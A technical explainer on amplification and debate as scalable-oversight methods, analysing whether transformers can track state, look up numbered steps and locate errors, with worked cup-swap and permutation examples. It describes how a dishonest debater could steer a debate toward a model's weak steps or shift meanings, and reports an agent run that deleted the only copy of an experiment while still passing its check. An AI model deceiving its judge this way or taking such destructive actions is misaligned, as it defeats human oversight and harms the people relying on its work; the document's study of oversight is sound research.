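# State tracking and positional indexing in transformers as requirements for amplification and debate

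## Why overseers ask for the state at a given step

Amplification and debate are two proposed methods for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. In both methods, an overseer with little time replaces the large question of whether the work is correct with many smaller ones. Many of these are about a particular step, such as what the state was after step 40 or at which step the work went wrong. The language models that would have to answer them are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that often has trouble with such questions.

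A language model that drafts a legal contract has to get every passage right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use this example because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But it would be too expensive to have experts read the whole document each time the model needs a piece of feedback. Agents, which are models that act over many steps by running commands or editing files, raise the same difficulty. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its final check, so anyone who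 looked only at the outcome would have missed the damage. With systems more capable than people, even reading everything may not help, because a person may be unable to tell whether such a system's justification for its own work is valid, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

### Amplification, distillation and debate

In amplification, an overseer answers a question with the help of several copies of the model under training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a procedure in which the overseer H thinks of a subquestion, a copy of the model X answers it, and H asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H puts together an answer to the original question. H can answer a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document without reading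 all of it, by splitting the question into ones about smaller and smaller parts until each depends on an isolated fact. It is unsettled whether real questions can be split this neatly. In the 2018 experiments, H was a hand-written program and the tasks were small algorithmic puzzles.

In the distillation step that follows, X learns to give directly the answer that H and the copies reached in several calls. H then works with the improved X, and the cycle repeats. The subquestions serve only to produce training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to reach its answers by some other procedure. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the model must predict the output of a system that thinks for much longer than it does, so distillation works only where there is a faster way to compute the answer. There may be no faster way when the answer is the state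 reached after a long chain of dependent steps.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The verifier (the human judge, or a machine in the judge's place) sees only one of the enormous number of possible lines of argument. If the dispute is about a process of n steps, one debater states the result after n steps and after n/2, the opponent picks the half that contains the falsehood, and they keep halving until one step remains for the verifier to check. A thousand steps take about ten halvings, and each halving requires a claim about the state at a numbered step.

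### What a transformer does before it answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which processes these lists in a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, which computes a weighted sum, at each place in the text, of information from other places. The weights depend on how well the contents match, so the network can easily find information by its content. For example, it can link a pronoun to a name several pages back.

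Finding something by its number is a separate skill, called positional indexing. A plain weighted sum is the same whatever the order of the tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's list of numbers a second list that encodes its position. This gives the network information about order, but it does not guarantee that the network can go from "step 40" to the place in the text where step 40 appears.

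A forward pass is one run through the stack of layers, and it yields one token. The designers fix the number of layers in advance (six in the original stacks), so a question about four steps gets the same depth of computation as one about four thousand. Within a pass, each layer reads only from the layer below. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that information can therefore travel at most L steps in a network of L layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) contrasts the vast amount of parallel computation a transformer does with the small amount of serial computation it can do per pass. Theorists make this limit precise with circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits they need.

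Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the usual way around the limit. The model produces intermediate tokens before its answer, and every later forward pass reads them. Later passes can then build on earlier results, so the amount of serial computation can grow with the task.

### Three cups and a ball

Three cups stand in places 1, 2 and 3, with a ball under one of them, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The state of a process is everything about it at one moment that its later steps depend on, which here is the ball's place. An update is one step that turns the current state into the next, which here is a swap. A transcript is a step-by-step written record of the process. The example below shows four swaps, the ball's true place after each, and a transcript with a mistake in it.

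| Step | Swap | True place of the ball | Place given in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |

"Where is the ball after step 3?" is a state query. To answer it, the model must compute the ball's place, which is 3, from the starting place and the list of swaps. This is called state tracking.

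"Which place does the transcript give for step 3?" is a lookup query, so the model only has to find the entry. The right answer is 2, even though the ball is not there.

An overseer who asks at which step the transcript goes wrong is making a location query, and the answer is step 3, the source of the error. The entry for step 4 is also false, but it follows correctly from the entry for step 3, because swapping cups 1 and 3 does not move a ball under cup 2.

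### How one query fails while another works

Models without written reasoning do worst on state queries. In *Statler* (2023), GPT-3 played this same game and did better when it wrote down the state after every swap than when it answered only at the end. The gap grew with the number of swaps. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) gave later models ten swaps in text. When the models answered immediately, GPT-4o was right 33.0% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With written reasoning, they reached 98.2% and 100%.

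Models can easily read a single update but have trouble combining updates. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested models on arrangements of five items. A model with 0.8 billion parameters gave the right arrangement in 296 of 299 trials after one event, but in only 2 of 299 after two events. A 27-billion-parameter model gave the right arrangement after two events in 3 of 100 trials without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it.

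Newer models can track state for much longer when they are allowed to reason. Lee also wrote five documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, and Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five. Sonnet used a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens per document. Four of the ten models solved none, although they could read the swaps. When Lee asked those four only to list the swaps, fifty lines at a time, and had an ordinary program combine them, all four got every document right. Listing lines in order is easier than jumping to line 731, so this test favours lookup. The kind of update also matters. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), frontier models did well when an update overwrote a value, but did worse as length increased when it incremented or swapped values.

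A model can fail to look up the right input even when the state update is trivial. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024) trained small models to write the running parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The state is one bit, which the model has just written, so it only has to find the next input bit. Models trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits began making errors soon after the twentieth bit, where their attention no longer landed on the right input bit. Putting matching random labels beside each input bit and its output fixed the problem for strings of up to 60 bits, the longest tested, because the model could now search for a label. The models had at most 560 million parameters, so the twenty-bit limit is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between finding by content and finding by position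 still applies to them.

Counting positions remains hard for much larger models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a string contained. The median limit for exact counting was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning reasoning on did not change the median. A model that had to find the 400th step of an unnumbered transcript by counting would face a similar difficulty, at least if the steps looked alike. Yet three of these models could carry out sequences of updates several times longer than their counting limits. A model can write a named running value into its reasoning and find it there later.

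Models can also fail at location queries, which ask where an error occurs. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to find a logical mistake but could correct it once given its location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gave models a correct solution to compare against, but GPT-4o still found the first wrong step in only 63.6% of grade-school solutions and 43.7% of more advanced ones. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate the error.

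Long agent runs are harder still. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models as judges, and the best of them found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, while accuracy at marking individual steps dropped by 4 to 13 points. Length probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty. A mistake in an agent run is a bad decision, which is less clearly defined than a ball being in the wrong place, and the judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a generation behind the models in Lee's room-swap test. Rahman and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model that located first mistakes better than the frontier judges did, so training can improve this skill.

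### What "reliable" has to mean here

Overseers use amplification or debate for work that is too long for people to check, and so very likely longer than the examples in training. Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training, and a good score on short inputs is poor evidence of it. Lee's 27-billion-parameter model, with written reasoning, got every trial right at 8, 16 and 32 events, but it got the full sequence of states right in only 23 of 25 trials at 64 events, 6 of 8 at 128, and 1 of 4 at 256. *Indexing* (2026) cautions that a model can succeed at small lengths even when there is a proven limit at large ones, and that a failed training run does not show that a task is impossible.

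A single error can also make every later state wrong. In one of Lee's tests, a model read a stream of 43,687 events and a program combined them. The model misread event 278, and the state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

Average accuracy is also misleading because an opponent in a debate helps to choose the step. If a model gives the right state at 198 steps out of 200, it is right 99% of the time on a step drawn at random, but a dishonest debater who knows the two bad steps can steer every debate towards one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define a debate protocol as one in which the honest side must win with high probability against every strategy the other side could use, even one with unlimited computing time. Amplification has no opponent in its design, but its subanswers all come from copies of one model, so an overseer has no reason to assume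 that the errors fall at random.

The question to hold on to, for any such scheme, is which of these queries it needs and whether the model can answer them.

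## Listing the queries an amplification scheme makes

When an overseer splits a question, a model or some other source has to answer the resulting subquestions. The rule for splitting therefore determines which state, lookup and location queries an amplification scheme makes, and a designer can list them from the rule before training anything. The rules that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 are short enough to work through by hand.

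### The training loop

Besides the overseer H and the model X, which is a transformer, the system includes H', another transformer that learns to imitate H. H' saves labour, since in a real application H would be a person whose time is expensive.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question from a distribution of training questions, H answers it with X's help, and the system records each of H's decisions.
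2. H' trains on these records, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The system draws more questions, and H' handles them in H's place with X's help. Each run yields a question paired with an answer.
4. X trains on these pairs, which is the distillation step.

At first X answers at random. But H can answer the easiest questions without X, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions. X learns those answers too, so the range of questions it can answer keeps growing.

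Each question concerns a context, such as a table or a graph. X reads all of it, but H sees only the parts H asks about. To let H ask, each task has a few primitive questions about single facts, which an oracle answers immediately and always correctly.

### Thirteen steps around a permutation

A permutation σ sends each item x in a set to an item σ(x) in the same set, with no two items sent to the same one. Applying σ to x k times gives σ^k(x). The current item is the state, one application of σ is an update, and "what is σ^k(x)?" is a state query about step k. In the permutation powering task, X has to answer state queries for k from 2 to 63. The only primitive question is "what is σ(x)?"

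H splits the questions with two rules, one for even exponents and one for odd:

- σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))
- σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose σ is a permutation of five items that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2 and 2 to 1. To find σ^13(1), H would need the following answers if it split every question as far as possible.

| Question | Pieces, in order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ^13(1) | σ^6(1) = 4, σ^6(4) = 3, σ(3) = 5 | 5 |
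| σ^6(1) | σ^3(1) = 5, σ^3(5) = 4 | 4 |
| σ^6(4) | σ^3(4) = 2, σ^3(2) = 3 | 3 |
| σ^3(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 3, σ(3) = 5 | 5 |
| σ^3(5) | σ(5) = 2, σ(2) = 1, σ(1) = 4 | 4 |
| σ^3(4) | σ(4) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 | 2 |
| σ^3(2) | σ(2) = 1, σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 3 | 3 |

That makes seven questions to split and 13 primitive questions, three for each of the four cubes and one for the extra σ at the top. Following the arrows one at a time also takes 13 lookups, so full splitting saves no work. It does make the tree shallow, with three levels of splitting here and only five for exponents from 32 to 63.

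H has to make the queries in order, because it cannot ask for σ^6(4) until it knows that σ^6(1) is 4. If X wrongly answered 2, H would then ask for σ^6(2), and even a correct answer to that question would lead to the wrong result.

H' has a simpler task than X. The system writes exponents in binary, where 13 is 1101. Dropping the last digit leaves 110, which is 6, and the dropped digit shows whether to apply σ one extra time. H' therefore only has to drop a digit and copy X's last answer into the next question, without ever seeing the whole permutation.

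In training, the system splits each question only once instead of building the full tree. For σ^13(1), it makes two calls to X and one to the oracle, and X has to give σ^6(1) and σ^6(4) directly. X then trains on the pair "σ^13(1), 5" so that it can answer that question directly too. X must therefore learn to answer every state query in the tree, including the one at the top, in a single call. X had six layers for reading the context and three for answering, and it produced no written reasoning.

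Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, see answering in a single call as the main benefit of distillation, because a full tree of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They warn that it is not generally possible to distil an exponential tree into one call. Their example is that a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even if it trains on correct answers.

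Permutations are a favourable case. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a related task in which the model composes k permutations from its input with k others stored in its weights. They proved that log2 k + 1 layers are enough, or seven for k = 64, because each layer can double the number of steps covered. However, their construction would need about 37,000 numbers per token at this size, and X had 512. They also proved that a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially many examples or steps if trained only on the longest compositions, and that adding shorter ones removes this obstacle.

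### Assignments, and the other three tasks

Sequential assignments come closer to an ordinary process, because each step is different. The context is a table for a function f and a list of definitions, for example:

- a := 3
- b := 5
- c := f(a, b)
- d := f(c, a)

Suppose the table gives f(3, 5) = 2 and f(2, 3) = 7. To find the value of d, H asks the oracle for the definition of d and learns that it is f(c, a). H asks X for the values of c and a, which are 2 and 3, then asks the oracle for f(2, 3) and gets 7. The questions to X are state queries, since X has to compute the values. The questions to the oracle are lookups by name, so the line that defines d could be anywhere in the list. If H had asked for the fourth definition instead, the oracle would have needed positional indexing.

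The table below lists the questions in all five tasks, along with the number of times the system called H during training.

| Task | Questions for X | Primitive questions for the oracle | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σ^k(x)? | What is σ(x)? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all inputs that match a pattern? | What is f(x)? | 10,000 |
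| Union find | Which label does x's part of the graph have? Which vertex lies on the way to the label, and how far is it? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? What is the first vertex on the way? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | 24,000 |

None of these is a location query, because no task contains a faulty transcript to examine.

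To find the first vertex on the way from x to y, the shortest-path rule has H start by asking X that same question. H then gets another candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the better one. The question never gets smaller, so decomposing it repeatedly would never reach a base case. The rule works only because X improves during training and gives H a better starting guess each time.

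### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning, in which X trains on correct answers. Both started at size 8 and worked up to size 64. Under amplification, the size increased by one whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The amplified system produced those answers, so this rule needed no outside source of correct answers.

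Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown. Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Amplification needed less outside help but did not save computation, because X still had to train on a huge number of questions, and each one took about twice as much computation since the system had to produce the answer itself. The count of calls to H also excludes the oracle's answers to primitive questions.

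For permutation powering, the researchers also plotted accuracy by depth. The amplified system soon squared and cubed permutations almost perfectly, since those tasks require only the oracle. At every depth, X was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needs several correct answers from X at once. Errors therefore build up with depth.

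### What the experiments took for granted

The oracle never gave H a wrong value for σ(x) or a wrong definition of d. In a scheme built on language models, a model or a tool would have to supply these facts, and a model can misread them.

X received the context as an unordered set of facts with no position encoding. It could find a fact such as "4 goes to 3" by looking for the 4, but it could not look up the third fact in the list, because its input had no order. The cup game from the introduction doesn't fit this format unless each swap includes its step number, since the same swap can occur at steps 1 and 3. The experiments therefore never tested lookup by position. Yet OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, gives "identify if a specific line in a log file is suspicious" as an example of a small task for a human, and someone has to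 find that line before the human can judge it.

The test questions were also limited to the same range of sizes as the training questions. A third were at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between, so the results don't cover a permutation of 65 items or an exponent of 1,000.

The most demanding assumption is that the training questions cover every subquestion H will ask, as well as the questions people care about. X learns to answer only what it trains on. If X trained on σ^13 but never on σ^6, its answers about σ^6 would remain guesses, H would combine two of those guesses to answer a question about σ^13, and X would train on the result.

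Christiano and colleagues chose their questions to prevent this. For permutation powering, they divided the questions equally among the exponent ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Halving an exponent and rounding down moves it to the next range down, as with 13, 6 and 3, so X trained on many questions at each level. If they had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63, over half of the questions would have come from the top range and only about 3% would have been squares and cubes, on which all the others depend.

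This is harder to arrange outside a toy problem, and the researchers say that the designer would be responsible for it in a more realistic setting. The theoretical paper *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a training distribution that gives every possible question some chance of appearing. A real model needs more than a nonzero chance of seeing each question. Evans and colleagues list the choice of distribution among their open questions.

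X also has to train on separate subquestions in the form in which H will ask them, because training on full transcripts is not enough. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, proved that a model can do perfectly on complete written solutions like those it trained on and still fail when it gets one of the subproblems alone. In a long solution, the model may answer a subproblem by copying a number that happens to be nearby, which is missing when the subproblem comes alone.

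Today's recursive agents are language models that hand subtasks to copies of themselves. They invent the subquestions as they go, so a designer may not know them in advance. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that these subquestions are numerous and have no known correct answers to train on. A designer can still log the subtasks and see what kinds of query they contain, but this samples the list of queries instead of deriving it.

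### A decomposition that asks for numbered steps

Some decompositions do refer to steps by number. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a general one to show how hard a problem amplification could solve with an ideal model. HCH is the limit of amplification, in which every helper can consult helpers of its own, and "weak" means that they exchange only ordinary text. In this decomposition, the overseer works out what a Turing machine does. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape and moves at most one place per step. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of modes, and its full state is the mode, the contents of the tape and the position of the head.

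The overseer asks for this state in small pieces, using two kinds of question:

- What are the machine's mode and the symbol under its head after step i?
- Which symbol is j places from the head after step i?

The overseer answers the question about the mode by asking three questions about step i − 1: one about the mode and the symbol under the head, and one about each of the two symbols beside it. The question about a symbol further away takes two questions about step i − 1, one to work out which way the head moved and one to get the symbol. Full splitting multiplies the number of questions by about 2.4 per step, for a total of up to 13,859 in a ten-step process. At most 121 of these are different, so an overseer who stored the answers would avoid nearly all the work.

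The proof relies on enormous step numbers being short to write, since even a hundred-digit number fits easily into a question. But the model must then give the state after that many steps in a single call. An ideal model can do this by assumption, but a real transformer in general cannot.

The overseer can also word the questions so that they contain no step numbers. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the overseer copies the machine's whole state into the question, carries out one step, and asks a helper what the machine will finally output from the new state. The helper still has to track the state through all the remaining steps, but it no longer has to find a step by its number. However, the whole tape must fit into the question. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* avoids this by describing questions that hold pointers, which are references a helper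 can open when needed. A helper that carries out one step then needs to see only the part of the tape at the head. What a helper must be able to do therefore depends on the wording of the subquestions as well as the task, and a designer can often change the wording.

### A procedure for any decomposition

1. Write down the splitting rule, including the questions that the overseer can answer without the model.
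2. Work through one small case by hand until nothing is left to split, as with σ^13(1). Note each kind of question and who answers it. If a question doesn't get smaller, as in the shortest-path task, the scheme depends on the model improving during training.
3. Label each question as a state, lookup or location query. Note whether the answerer finds its data by step number, by name or by pointer, or has it in the question already.
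4. If the scheme includes distillation, mark every question that the model will have to answer in one call, up to and including the original question. Write down the largest number of steps that each one covers.
5. For every question that an oracle answers on paper, decide what will answer it in practice. If the answer is a model, add the question to the model's list.
6. Check that the training questions include every kind on the model's list, in the overseer's wording and at the sizes the overseer will use.

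## Listing the queries a debate makes

As with amplification, a designer can list a debate's queries from its rules. But in a debate, one model has to find where the other went wrong. That is a location query, which none of the amplification tasks contained.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) set out two protocols for deterministic processes. Debater A claims a final result, debater B disputes it, and the verifier settles the dispute by checking one step. Both debaters know the starting state and the rules of the process. A step may include a question to an oracle, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair.

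### Halving the dispute

The halving protocol is an exact version of the procedure sketched in the introduction. Every round begins with A claiming that the process goes from one state to another in t steps. In the first round, the two states are the starting state and A's final state, and t is the total number of steps, T.

1. A gives the state halfway through, after t/2 steps.
2. B says which half contains a lie.
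3. The debate continues in the half that B disputes. If that is the first half, the next claim runs from the old starting state to the middle state. If it is the second half, the next claim runs from the middle state to the old final state.
4. Once the claim covers a single step, the verifier carries out that step and checks the result.

The paper's specification appears to swap the two cases in line 3, so that the debate would move to the second half when the lie is in the first. The proof works only with the rule as given here.

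The proof works because a claim is true if both its halves are true. So when A's claim is false, at least one half is false whatever middle state A gives, and B can dispute that half. After log2 T rounds of this, A is defending a false claim about one step, which the verifier rejects. When A's claim is true and A always gives the true middle state, both halves are true, so A wins whatever B chooses.

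A process of 2^20 steps, or about a million, takes 20 rounds. For a process with T steps and a state of size S, Theorem 5.1 in the paper shows that the honest debater does O(T log T) work, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T. The verifier does O(S log T) work and asks the oracle a constant number of questions. The verifier's work depends on S because it must read one middle state per round and check that it is well formed. If each state were 10,000 words long, the verifier would read about 200,000 words over 20 rounds.

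### Eight swaps and one lie

Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone makes eight swaps. A claims that the ball ends up in place 1, but it ends up in place 5.

| Step | Swap | True place of the ball | A's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
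| 5 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 and 5 | 5 | 1 |

The lie is at step 6, and the false entries for steps 7 and 8 follow correctly from it. The halving protocol takes three rounds:

1. A says that the ball is in place 4 after step 4. This is true, so B disputes the second half, steps 5 to 8.
2. A says that the ball is in place 1 after step 6. This is false, so B disputes the first half, steps 5 and 6.
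3. A says that the ball is in place 1 after step 5. This is true, so B disputes the second half, which is step 6 alone.

The verifier now has to decide whether swapping cups 1 and 2 leaves a ball in place 1. It doesn't, so A loses. Under the swapped rule, the debate would have moved to steps 1 to 4 after the first round. Every entry there is true, so A would have won.

B compares A's middle state with the true one, and disputes the first half if they differ or the second half if they match. The disputed part then always starts from a true state and ends in a false one.

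A can move the lie to different steps but cannot remove it. In round 2, A could have truthfully said that the ball was at place 2 after step 6. A would then have had to defend the claim that steps 7 and 8 take the ball from place 2 to place 1, and B would have disputed that instead.

### Writing out the whole transcript

In the cross-examination protocol, A writes the transcript of all T steps at the start. B names one faulty step and the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and the entry for the disputed step, then carries out the step.

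In the eight-swap example, A would write out the right-hand column of the table. B would name step 6 and say that it depends on entry 5. The verifier would look up entries 5 and 6 and the sixth swap, and find that the ball should have moved to place 2. B has to name the right step, because if B named step 7, the verifier would find that entry 7 follows correctly from entry 6, and A would win with a false result.

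The proof is that if A's final result is false, at least one entry must fail to follow from the entries it depends on, and an honest B can find one by running the process. A true transcript has no such entry. Theorem 5.3 gives the same O(T log T) work for the honest debaters and a constant number of oracle questions, but the verifier's work falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of an oracle question. This work no longer depends on the size of the state, because the verifier never reads a whole state.

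This saving depends on how A writes the transcript. In the paper, each entry records only the one symbol written at that step, so the full state is spread over many entries, and a step may depend on entries far back. For example, step 900 of an agent's run might read a file that the agent last changed at step 212. The proof does not cover a dishonest B who makes a correct step look faulty by naming the wrong entries, such as an older change to that file at step 150. One remedy would be to let A reply by naming a later change to the same file, which the verifier could confirm with one more lookup.

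*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the process as a circuit, a fixed network of simple logic gates. The wiring is known in advance, so the verifier can work out for itself which inputs a gate depends on. A writes down the value of every gate, and B points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The verifier reads log2(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, that is 20 bits for the number of the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs. The verifier cannot do much better, because it must read at least log2 n bits if the result depends on all n bits of the input.

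The 2026 paper also describes a protocol without a transcript. The debaters start at the circuit's output gate and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's inputs, until they reach a bit of the original input that the verifier can check. The verifier reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth, meaning the number of gates on its longest path. The protocol suits wide, shallow calculations, such as a tree of depth 20 that combines a million separate facts. If a circuit follows a long chain of updates one by one, the protocol works poorly because the depth grows with the number of steps.

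### Who answers which query

For the eight swaps, the queries divide up as follows.

| Question | Kind | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the ball after step i? | State | A, for steps 8, 4, 6 and 5. B also computes these to check A. | A, for steps 1 to 8 |
| Where is the lie? | Location | B, three times, with two halves to choose from | B, once, with eight steps to choose from |
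| Which entry does step 6 depend on? | Lookup | Nobody, since the last claim already contains it | B |
| What does A say for steps 5 and 6? | Lookup | Verifier | Verifier |
| What is swap 6? | Lookup | Verifier | Verifier |
| Where does swap 6 take a ball in place 1? | State, one update | Verifier | Verifier |

The verifier has the easiest job in both protocols. It never computes more than one update, and an ordinary program can fetch the entries it needs, so even a verifier that is poor at positional indexing could do the job.

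Under halving, A gives only 20 middle states for a process of 2^20 steps, instead of a million entries. The first is the state after step 524,288, which a transformer could not be expected to work out in one forward pass, so A would have to write a private transcript before the debate began. In each round, A would then look up the middle state in that transcript by step number. In the cross-examination protocol, A writes the entries in order, so each is one update away from entries it has already written.

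B's job differs more. Under halving, B sees only a few widely spaced states and has to compute the ones in between. With the whole transcript, B can avoid state tracking if each entry contains the full state. B takes A's entry for step t − 1, applies update t, and compares the result with A's entry for step t. This replaces one hard location query with T separate questions about single updates, one for each step. Copies of B could answer these in parallel, but B must not miss the faulty step.

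### Somebody still has to run every step

Both theorems assume that the honest debaters can run all T steps without a mistake. In the halving proof, an honest B runs the process from both the start and the middle of each disputed stretch, for a total of almost 2T steps. B could instead run the process once, in T steps, and save every state. The proofs show that short checks suffice once somebody has computed the states, but they don't show whether a transformer can compute them.

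The debaters also need to know what the oracle would answer. In training, they would predict human judgements from what they have already learned, and only the verifier's questions would go to human raters. This keeps the human effort per debate constant, however long the process is. But if an honest debater mispredicts one judgement early on, its later states may all be wrong, and it could lose to a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating how accurate the debaters would be, and leave open whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

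One of their examples shows what a step could look like, using a variant of the protocol for uncertain human judgement. A follows a written plan to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. If B objects that A was wrong to exclude a study as flawed, the raters judge only that study. B still has to notice the bad exclusion among A's other decisions.

B's skill matters even more after training, because B is then the only one looking for faulty steps. The 2023 proposal is to keep running the debate when people use the system, but without human raters, and to trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

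Earlier theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so halving could settle a dispute about 2^100 steps in 100 rounds, although no real debater could carry out that many steps. The 2023 theorems are more realistic because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But they cover only work that a person could in principle check by reading the whole transcript. They therefore leave out obfuscated arguments, in which an honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot find it.

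The 2026 results on circuits again assume unlimited debaters, and they count only the bits that the verifier reads, not the length of the transcript. They also show that the verifier can read even less if A writes out the verifier's calculation, so that B can point to a single faulty gate in it. In the halving protocol, the verifier would then not have to read 20 whole states. But this works only if the debaters know exactly how the verifier calculates, which they would not if the verifier were a person or a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both bounded debaters and opaque verifiers as open problems.

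### Holding a debater to one meaning

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. It was originally meant to stop a debater from changing the meaning of its words partway through a debate. A question about prime numbers illustrates the problem.

There are four primes between 0 and 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each part is true on its own, but only if it includes 5, so the debater's total counts 5 twice.

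Cross-examination lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater that does not know which part is under attack. The opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second part is false, since only 7 is left. If it says yes, the two parts overlap and the opponent can dispute the addition. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the contradiction to the judge.

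Halving has the same weakness when a state is too large to write down. A can then only describe the middle state loosely, and can interpret the description one way to defend the first half and another way to defend the second. The 2023 protocol avoids this by having A write the whole transcript before B chooses a step. Its formal definition also lets the debaters and the verifier question independent copies. With language models, the designer can easily create such a copy by running the model again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

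These two ways of committing A lead to different queries. If A has written a transcript, a later question about step 40 is a lookup query. Without a transcript, it is a state query, and a fresh copy has to work through the steps again to answer it. If an honest model makes tracking errors, its copies could then contradict one another and look dishonest, so a written transcript is safer wherever the process is short enough to write out.

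*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way. One of its open problems is how to restore counterarguments, and then cross-examination, to prover-estimator debate, a later protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments.

### Proofs with a single prover

Debate needs an honest debater as capable as the dishonest one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single untrusted model, the prover, which has to convince the verifier.

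This cannot work for every process that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every one of a million human judgements, the verifier has to check them all, because a single false one could change the result. Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, in which the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for these has four steps:

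1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code computed from this record, called a hash. The prover cannot feasibly change the record afterwards without the verifier noticing.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions in the record at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

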